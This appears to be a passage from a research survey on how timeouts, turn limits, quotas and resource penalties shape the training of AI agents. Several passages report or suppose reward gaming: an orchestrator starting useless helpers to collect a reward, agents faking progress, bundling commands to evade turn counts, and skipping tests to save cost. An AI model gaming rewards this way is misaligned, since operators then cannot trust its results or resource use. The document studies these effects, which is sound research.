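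In training, a correct repair to one of these tasks could get zero reward because of a setting the agent can't influence. Before training begins, Amazon's software now checks under the job's own limits that each task's known repair passes and an empty one fails. The check doesn't cover every correct solution an agent might write, because some may need more memory or time than the known repair.

### More or less time for the same model

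Time limits can have much larger effects than memory limits. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by as much as 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could solve the tasks but had run out of time. Anthropic also noticed, but did not formally measure, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them. Under a fixed timeout, slower responses would leave an agent less time to run commands.

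Relaxing one limit can make another more damaging. In *JevSpawn* (2026), agents played the number puzzle 2048 with a cap on rounds. Without a time limit, raising the cap from 36 rounds to 108 increased the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second limit, 85% of the 108-round games timed out and scored zero, which reduced the average to 125. In training, raising the turn limit without raising the timeout could likewise discourage long attempts that were going well.

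In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and varied the time limit. The full limit was 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task, and the shortest was 1/128 of that. Every model scored higher with more time, but the models used the time differently.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked until almost the end of every time limit. They ran slow commands in the background so that they could keep working. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82–88% of the time, whatever the limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60–75%. The two Claude models started background jobs less often, and at the longer limits they spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Astra was 5 to 7 points ahead of Fable at limits up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable was 10 points ahead at the full limit.

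Running jobs in the background is an efficient way to get more done in limited time, so a tight timeout may encourage an agent to run more processes at once. Only a quota on processes, memory or processor time would limit this.

Just telling a model about a limit can change its behaviour. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft design and 7.1 higher on a storm-surge forecast. No run reached either limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus had planned its work around the stated time. When told it had four hours, it often stopped working on the aircraft after about one. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and scored the same whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

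A trainer who shortens a timeout and announces the new value changes both when the harness stops a rollout and how much the model attempts. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling every copy of a model that the limit is four hours, but stopping some copies at four hours and others at eight.

An operator with a fixed amount of machine time must also choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, judged on the cases the agent could see. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that the gains from longer attempts levelled off earlier on machine-learning tasks. With six hours to divide among attempts, giving each attempt more than three hours hardly improved the best result. Agents allowed twelve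 hours used much less time on average.

### Short, long and growing turn limits in training

Researchers have varied the turn limit more than any other limit on agents in training. It caps the number of exchanges between an agent and its environment. Like a machine quota, it determines which attempts can succeed and therefore which ones training reinforces.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to carry out tasks on websites. The training method keeps only successful rollouts and makes every action in them more likely. With a limit of five steps, the model imitates only quick successes, but with a limit of twenty it also imitates successes that include a lot of pointless clicking.

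On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the model trained with a limit of five steps learned quickly at first but then got worse. In evaluation, it often stopped too early, even though it could take up to 30 steps. This is evidence that a habit learned under a limit can persist after the limit is raised. The model trained with a limit of 20 steps learned more slowly. Early in training, it learned to treat going back and trying random links as actions that earn reward.

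A larger experiment compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. It used WebArena and WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites.

| Turn limit in training | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena | Steps per rollout during WebVoyager training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% | – |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% | Fell continuously |
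| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% | Rose sharply |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% | Fell, then rose |

The short limit made the agent hastier, and the long one made it wander. On WebVoyager, training with 30 steps left the model worse than before training. With the growing limit, the model seems to have learned direct solutions first and then learned when exploring is worthwhile. But on Amazon and GitHub, the model trained with ten steps did better than the one trained with the growing limit, partly because the latter used search engines when it could have used the site's own filters.

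The best rate of increase is less certain. A model trained with limits of 10, 20 and then 30 steps had a success rate of 32.25% on a small WebArena test, compared with 29.50% for a model whose limit rose by one step per training round, a difference of about two tasks out of 62. The slower schedule also reached only 20 steps by the end of the ten rounds, so the two models finished training under different limits.

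*AgentGym-RL* (2025) found a similar problem with long limits. Models that started training with many turns fell into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and training often collapsed. The paper's solution was also to raise the limit in stages.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) uses a controller to adjust the turn limit during training. On two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL v3, raising the limit stopped helping beyond a threshold that depended on the task. The controller settled near this threshold whether the limit started too high or too low. Setting the limit there can save machine time without giving up much performance. The same approach might work for timeouts, though they are harder to calibrate because their effect depends on how busy the machines are.

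Many trainers use shorter limits in training than in evaluation to save money. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gives a bug-repair agent 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context in training, but 150 turns and twice the context in evaluation, which needs only one rollout per task instead of several. The longer limit is meant to give the trained agent room to check its work. But if the agent has learned to finish within 60 turns, it may not use the extra turns, like the web agent that stopped early.

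Training can also make attempts longer. In *Singularity-Bench*, one model trained by other AI agents averaged 29.6 turns per attempt on new tasks, up from 19.4 before training. In another case, the share of attempts longer than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%.

### Longer timeouts in training

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a time limit in training. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by reading each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 733 turns and 8.9 hours per paper. Rollouts that long were too slow for training, so the team stopped them after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third.

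The agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of this kind of work, rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three successive stages. As training went on, the agent became more persistent, taking more turns, and its choices became less random.

These results don't establish that longer timeouts caused the improvement. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so the six-hour model had also received the most training. A fair comparison would need another model trained for just as long with a two-hour limit throughout. The harness also prevented the agent from ending a task early, which favours long attempts whatever the timeout.

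When an attempt timed out in this system, a judge model still scored the code the agent had written by then against a detailed list of requirements, so two interrupted attempts could earn different rewards. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) treats programs that train a small language model similarly. The sandbox kills the program after 1,500 seconds, but the attempt still counts if the program has already printed a valid measurement of its performance.

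Even with partial credit, a short timeout can keep an agent from practicing part of the job. Liu and colleagues' agent reads and writes code early in an attempt, then spends more of its time on experiments. With a two-hour limit, it gets a lot of practice at coding, which takes little compute, and less at managing long computations that take much more. If an agent is most likely to waste processor time in those later experiments, early training would give it few opportunities to learn to avoid that waste.

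Because nearly all the rollouts started together and reached the two-hour limit together, the timeout also overwhelmed the judge with requests while the machines that ran the rollouts sat idle. Liu and colleagues now start the next batch during judging and carry unfinished rollouts over to the next round.

Some trainers show the agent how much of its allowance is left. Theory suggests that an agent needs this information to pace itself. After each command, *SWE-Master* (2026) tells a bug-repair agent how many turns remain. *Timely Machine* (2026) instead reports elapsed time, which includes the time the model spends writing and the time its tools take to run.

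### Changing what happens at the limit

A trainer can also leave the limit alone and change how it scores the attempts that reach it. Much of this research began with models that write long answers without using tools. DAPO, an influential training method from 2025, included two approaches, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. One masks every answer that reaches the maximum length, because the text before the cut may have been correct. The other lowers the reward gradually once an answer passes a safe length:

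penalty = λ × (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length)

λ sets the size of the penalty. If the safe length is 16,000 tokens, the maximum is 20,000 and λ is 1, an answer of 18,000 tokens loses 0.5 and an answer of 19,000 loses 0.75. The penalty gives the model a signal before it reaches the limit, whereas masking gives no signal even at the limit. DeepSWE, a coding agent from the same year, extended masking to rollouts that reached a limit on time, steps or context.

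*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* compared the effects of masking different shares of truncated answers when training models to write code. Masking 30% of them made answers grow towards the limit almost as fast as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly but then declined, and the answers became less varied. With less masking, the models improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

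The most stable version masked a truncated answer only if it had no repeated passages and was not known to be wrong. Other truncated answers counted as ordinary results, so the model still learned to avoid repeating itself. A trainer of agents could treat timeouts the same way, masking a rollout that was making progress and penalising one that had issued the same command forty times. This would avoid some of the harm of masking every timeout. However, a program would have to judge progress, and an agent could learn to fake progress by making small, useless changes between repeats.

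Agent developers have not settled on one approach. *Video-o3* (2026) trains a model to search long videos for clues, and masks rollouts that exceed the turn or context limit so that the limit doesn't discourage long searches. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) removes failures caused by the environment or gives them a neutral reward, and warns that penalising them can make training collapse. It also leaves very short successful rollouts out of its main training data, which discourages haste.

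By contrast, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) penalises its coding agent for reaching a limit. The reward is 1 for passing the hidden tests, 0 for an invalid submission, −0.01 for using up all 40 actions without submitting anything, and −1 for exceeding the stated runtime limits. The success rate rose over 200 updates, so the penalties didn't prevent learning, but there was no run without them to show whether they made the agent faster or more cautious.

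### Machine quotas in training

Training papers usually mention machine quotas only as part of the setup. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), for example, describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained in sandboxes with a 120-second session timeout, 1 to 8 GB of memory and no network access. Such settings may well affect the resulting policy, but no published experiment seems to have trained copies of an agent under different memory, process or disk quotas and compared what they learned.

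Yuan and colleagues trained agents in two kinds of sandbox and found almost equal gains on SWE-bench Verified, although the agents trained in containers had more than twice as many command timeouts. The three models improved by 3.4, 4.6 and 3.0 points after training in containers and by 3.4, 4.8 and 3.4 points after training in the lighter sandbox. The extra timeouts apparently did little damage to the models' ability to repair bugs. The agents may still have learned different habits, such as running fewer tests, which the success rate doesn't measure. Both kinds of sandbox had the same 300-second limit on the whole attempt, so the comparison did not test the effect of changing limits.

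The other evidence suggests that a tight memory quota would teach a model to use less memory. Suppose a model sometimes installs a large set of packages and sometimes writes the mathematical code itself. Only the second approach passes under the quota, so training makes it more likely. If the quota has the same kind of effect as the turn limit in *Thinking vs. Doing*, the model may keep writing its own code even on a machine with more memory. This prediction could be wrong for several reasons.

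The model must already use the less resource-intensive approach occasionally. If all eight attempts at a task install the packages and run out of memory, the model learns nothing from that group. A looser quota early in training might help, so that the model first learns to solve the task and later to solve it with fewer resources. This would reverse the usual schedule for turn limits, which start tight and become looser.

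The result also depends on how the trainer labels the failure. Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their limits as infrastructure errors, and many trainers retry or mask such errors. Those trainers would discard the attempts that show the large installation doesn't fit.

A tight quota might also teach an agent to submit its work unchecked, if its tests keep running out of memory. Anthropic's list of strategies that need generous limits includes test suites that use a lot of memory, and running the tests is often the best way to catch a mistake.

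A researcher could test how memory limits during training affect an agent's behavior by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different limits. Attempts would be killed at the recommended memory for some copies and at three times that amount for others, and a third group would have no limit. A killed attempt would count as the agent's failure for half the copies and be masked, meaning left out of the training update, for the rest. The researcher would then give every copy the same test on large machines and measure peak memory, installations, leftover processes and use of tests as well as success rate.

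Each setting would need several training runs, because results vary a good deal by chance. When Yan and colleagues compared two versions of their grading system in six pairs of runs, the difference between the final models ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. Those repeated runs would account for most of the cost, because even large sandboxes are cheap compared with GPUs.

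## Training agents to stay within a budget

A trainer can limit an agent from outside with a timeout or quota, or penalise resource use in the reward so that training favours ways of doing a task that use fewer resources. Researchers have tried such penalties mainly on tokens, searches and tool calls, which are easy to count, and hardly at all on the use of the machines that run the agent's commands.

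### Putting a price on cost

The trainer first chooses a budget, d, for the average rollout. The problem is then to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

"Expected" means averaged over the tasks and over the policy's random choices. Most training methods can maximise only a single number, so the trainer usually replaces the limit with a price, λ (lambda), and maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

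After each round of training, the trainer compares the average cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

new λ = λ + step size × (average cost − d), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose the budget is $10, rollouts average $30, λ starts at zero and the step size is 0.001. The first update raises λ to 0.02, so each dollar spent lowers the reward by 0.02. An agent that spends $5 to raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points still gains, because its expected reward rises by 0.20 and the penalty is only 0.10. If the average stays at $30 for two more rounds, λ reaches 0.06, and the penalty for the same $5 rises to 0.30, which is more than the gain. Once the average drops below $10, λ starts to fall. The agent may overspend for many rounds before λ is high enough, so at best the budget is met only by the end of training.

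A limit on average cost is a poor defence against runaway consumption. If 999 rollouts cost nothing and one costs $10,000, the average is $10, which meets a budget of $10 per rollout. The trainer may also fail to raise λ, the penalty on spending. With 512 rollouts in each round, 60% of rounds would contain no $10,000 rollout, and the trainer would lower λ after each one.

When a runaway occurs, its penalty can outweigh every other reward in its group. At λ = 0.01, a failed $10,000 rollout scores −100. If the other seven rollouts cost nothing and four of them succeed, the group-relative advantage is +0.39 for each success and +0.36 for each of the other three failures, so training encourages wrong answers almost as much as right ones. With the penalty capped at 1, the successes get +0.90, the other three failures −0.54 and the runaway −1.98. The cap keeps success and failure clearly separated,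 but it also penalizes a $10,000 mistake no more than a $100 one.

### A budget for every run

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) designed *Sauté RL* to make constraints hold in every run, because landing a plane safely 99% of the time, for example, may not be enough. The agent observes how much of its budget remains, and each action reduces that amount by what it uses. If the remainder drops below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty. An agent that follows the best policy for this problem never exceeds its budget, provided that staying within it is possible.

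An algorithm can't work with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, which only approximates the guarantee. The trained policy may also be far from the best one. A program that blocks purchases that would exceed the budget avoids both problems, but it doesn't help the agent plan. An agent told that it has $3 left can choose a smaller machine before the program blocks a larger one.

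A third kind of rule limits how often runs go over budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to each budget separately, so an agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by staying within generous ones. But a rule that lets 1% of runs overspend doesn't limit how much they overspend, so it would still allow one run in a thousand to cost $10,000.

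Knowing the remaining budget also helps an agent only between commands. If the agent starts an endless loop, it gets no update until the command returns, and by then the loop may have used up the whole budget.

### Shorter answers and fewer tool calls

The first experiments with language models budgeted the length of their output. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, each with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, so an answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3.

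The model scored about 1% below a version trained without length control. A second version, which could stop early, closed that gap and sometimes used half as many tokens as the first. The average length was within about 3% of the target on maths but off by 20–40% on unfamiliar kinds of question. Long and short answers can cancel out in these averages, and a few very long answers would barely change them.

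For agents, the obvious thing to count is tool calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls, m, grows:

factor = cos(mπ / (2m + c))

The constant c sets how fast the reward falls as calls increase. If c is 2, a correct answer keeps its full reward with no calls, 71% of it with one and 50% with two. The factor multiplies the reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing for using few calls. Another version compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls on the same question.

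Wang and colleagues report that the trained models made up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, and that correct answers per call rose by up to 215.4%. These may be the same result, since making 68.3% fewer calls at equal accuracy would raise correct answers per call by about 215%.

Later tests of this reward have had mixed results. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that it reduced a small model's accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. The paper's own method, which accounts for the difficulty of the problem, cut calls by 44.4% on a maths competition and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against charts, added the efficiency term from Wang and colleagues, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per question, and answers became half as long. The two papers used different tasks, and the model in *ToolSciVer* may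 have been making more unnecessary calls to begin with.

### Helper agents with nothing to do

Some agents can start other agents, which multiplies the compute and money that a bad decision can waste. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to do this. A main agent divides the task and gives the parts to helpers that run at the same time. Training changes only the main agent, and the helpers are fixed copies of earlier models.

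The team found that a main agent tends to fall back on doing everything itself, so it added a reward for starting helpers. But the agent could then collect this reward by starting many helpers without dividing the task meaningfully. The team therefore added another reward for the share of helpers that finished their assignments, and gradually reduced both rewards to zero so that only the result counted in the end. While the finishing reward lasts, an agent could presumably still earn it by giving its helpers trivial assignments.

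The team also limits what it calls critical steps. At each stage, it counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest helper:

critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

If the main agent takes one step and ten helpers take 20 steps each, the stage counts as 21 steps, although the agents took 201 in total. Ninety more helpers that each take five pointless steps would add 450 steps to the total without changing the count. The measure gives the agent no reason to start these extra helpers, but it doesn't penalize them either, because it limits waiting time rather than the total compute the helpers use.

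On a benchmark of broad web research, the helpers raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the system reached a given quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. These figures don't show how much computing the helpers used. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more helpers at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. So some of Kimi's helpers were probably not worth starting, at least for speed.

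### Budgets that change from task to task

A fixed penalty per token trains an agent to work at one level of effort, but an operator may want quick answers to some requests and thorough answers to others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes a requested effort level from 1 to 100 in the prompt during training, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the level rises. The trainer doesn't directly compare answers written at different levels, so a high-effort answer isn't marked down for being longer than a low-effort one.

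Lamb and colleagues, from Apple and Oxford, ran the broadest comparison so far. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone-style apps that an agent operates by writing Python. Each agent had a budget of tokens, app calls or turns, and the prompt at every turn included the total budget and the amount left.

Telling untrained models their budget had little effect. With 36 turns, they finished the task within budget only 37% and 19% of the time. Training with the better rewards improved on both these results and ordinary training with the same prompts. The table shows how some of these rewards score a rollout that overspends, where 1 is a success within budget and 0 is a failure within budget. The last column shows each method's average shortfall, in percentage points, from the best method at the same budget.

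| What happens above the budget | Success at 1.2 times the budget | Success at 100 times | Failure at 100 times | Gap to the best method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The rollout stops | – | – | – | 7.6 |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear deduction, up to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 14.0 |
| Gradual deduction, up to 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 3.8 |
| Linear deduction plus a learned price, each up to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | 2.9 |

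The linear deduction did worst, probably because a success at a hundred times the budget still scores 0.5, more than an honest failure within the budget. For an agent with a shell, this would reward a runaway job as long as it eventually produced the answer.

Stopping rollouts at the budget was also less effective than letting them finish and giving them no reward. Rollouts stopped at the budget contain no examples of overspending for training to discourage. But letting rollouts finish takes more compute, and a rollout stuck in an endless loop never finishes. A trainer of coding agents could instead stop rollouts at perhaps three times the stated budget.

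The fixed penalty generally made agents the most likely to finish within budget when nothing stopped them from exceeding it. But these agents completed fewer tasks than agents that merely got no reward when they went over, and Lamb and colleagues suspect that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit. Most comparisons use a single training run per method, so small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

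Agents trained with budgets of turns or app calls adjusted to new budget sizes, both within and outside the range used in training. Those trained with turn budgets kept their advantage on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. ASTRA has different tools, but the agent still operates them through Python and has a turn budget, so this isn't evidence that agents trained to save turns will also save memory or money.

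*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agents that answer questions with a search engine. In the first phase, the prompt included the number of searches left at every turn, and the allowance shrank from five to one. In the second phase, the agent received only the total at the start and had to keep count itself.

Correct answers earned a larger reward if they used fewer searches, and this bonus was smaller on questions the model usually got wrong. With one model on one benchmark, the full method scored 37.5%, compared with 34.8% when trained without the bonus. The published ratios of correct answers to searches imply about 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without it. The agents could also make use of search budgets they had never had in training. On another benchmark, their accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about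 42% with eight, while the strongest competing method levelled off around 37%.

### Whether a learned sense of cost lasts

The main argument for this kind of training is that the model keeps its habits even on machines where no one has set a quota. An agent that has learned to stop the servers it starts, for example, will still stop them on a laptop with no limits.

There is some evidence that training helps agents limit their own use of resources. Lamb and colleagues did not cut agents off when they reached the budget, so their agents stayed within it because of training and the prompt. The Kimi Team tested whether a model would use fewer tokens without being given a budget. Its training method, Toggle, alternates between phases with a token limit and phases without one, and applies the limit only to problems the model already solves often enough. Training on maths and programming also shortened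 the model's answers to general science and knowledge questions. On average, the model wrote 25–30% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

Agents can also keep economizing after their budget is raised. The Kimi Team found that models trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't use a larger one and cut their reasoning short on hard problems, which is why Toggle includes phases without a limit. Similarly, the web agent trained with five steps stopped too early when it had thirty.

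None of the agents complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. More capable agents may not remove that need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict during a task how much more they would spend. Stronger agents tended to predict better, but the correlation was only about 0.35. Training can also improve the predictions, they found.

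*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues against training agents to stay within a monetary budget, because changing tool prices would require frequent retraining and every practice call to a paid tool costs money. The paper instead adds a planner that simulates what a call might return and estimates later costs before the agent pays for the call. The objection about changing prices is strong for a model that has memorised them, but weaker for one that reads current prices in its prompt. Training on a simulated service would also avoid the cost of practice calls.

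### What a price can teach by mistake

Critics worry that penalizing resource use discourages exploration. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write fast programs for graphics processors over several attempts. When the team added a length penalty, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps, and the reward collapsed. This was a single run, and a milder penalty might have worked.

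Sun and colleagues found a smaller loss when they kept the bonus for saving searches at full strength on hard questions. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 35.4%, still slightly above the score without any bonus. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the model became cautious and explored less when only calls that affected the answer earned a reward, but made many redundant calls when any call earned one, useful or not.

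The successful methods mostly reward agents for using fewer resources only when the answer is correct, and weaken that incentive on hard problems. With those precautions, under-exploration looks manageable on tasks that need a few searches. It could be worse on long programming tasks, where an agent may have to run many experiments before its first success. Penalizing resource use on those tasks would leave fewer successes to learn from.

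Penalizing resource use may also lead agents to skip tests. If running a test suite carries a reward penalty of 0.05, it is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. An agent that is usually right would learn to submit without testing. Toggle reduced repeated checking in the model's written reasoning with little effect on scores, so many of those checks were redundant, but they did not involve running tests. None of these experiments measured whether a coding agent penalized for resource use runs fewer tests, or whether more faults then get past the grader.

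Agents may also reduce whatever the trainer counts while using more of something else. Lamb and colleagues observed a harmless form of this in which agents with a budget of ten turns made about 1.9 app calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns and about one after ordinary training. The prompt recommended combining calls, which is efficient. In a shell, the same habit could lead an agent to put a hundred commands in one script, which would count as one turn however much processor time it used.

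*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) counts each tool call, even if the model makes several in one step, and penalizes only those above an allowance based on a reference solution. This prevents an agent from hiding calls by combining them, but it still counts a file listing the same as a six-hour computation.

It is less clear that penalizing the use of one resource increases the use of others. In *ToolSciVer*, rewarding the model for making fewer tool calls also halved the length of its answers. But tool calls and text are closely linked, because the model has to write every call and often discusses the result. A background server is less closely linked to text, since an agent can start one with a few words and leave it running for hours without writing anything more.

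### Costs that no study has metered

The experiments with language models penalized agents for using tokens, turns, searches and tool calls. No published study appears to have trained an agent with a penalty for memory use, disk use, leftover background jobs or cloud charges. Running time has received slightly more attention, as with the coding agent that lost a full point for exceeding its runtime limit. But the penalty under such a rule is the same whether the agent keeps one processor busy or fifty.

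Most runaway consumption comes from the processes and machines that an agent's commands start, and current budgets could miss it entirely. A fork bomb takes one tool call and a few tokens, as does a command that rents five cloud machines. An agent that had learned to use no more tokens than it needed could still do either, since its token penalty would hardly change.

Most of the measurements needed for a better penalty on resource use already exist. The kernel counts processor seconds and peak memory for each control group, including what background jobs use, so an agent couldn't avoid the penalty by adding `&` to a command. Processor seconds would also be a fairer measure than elapsed time, which depends partly on how crowded the host is. The trainer could measure disk use and count leftover processes just before deleting the sandbox.

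Cloud machines are harder to price because they can keep costing money after the trainer has calculated the reward. The trainer could deduct the largest possible charge from the reward in advance and refund the unused part, as a hard spending limit does with a budget. An agent would then get a higher reward for shutting down a machine it no longer needs, even though the real bill arrives long after the training update.
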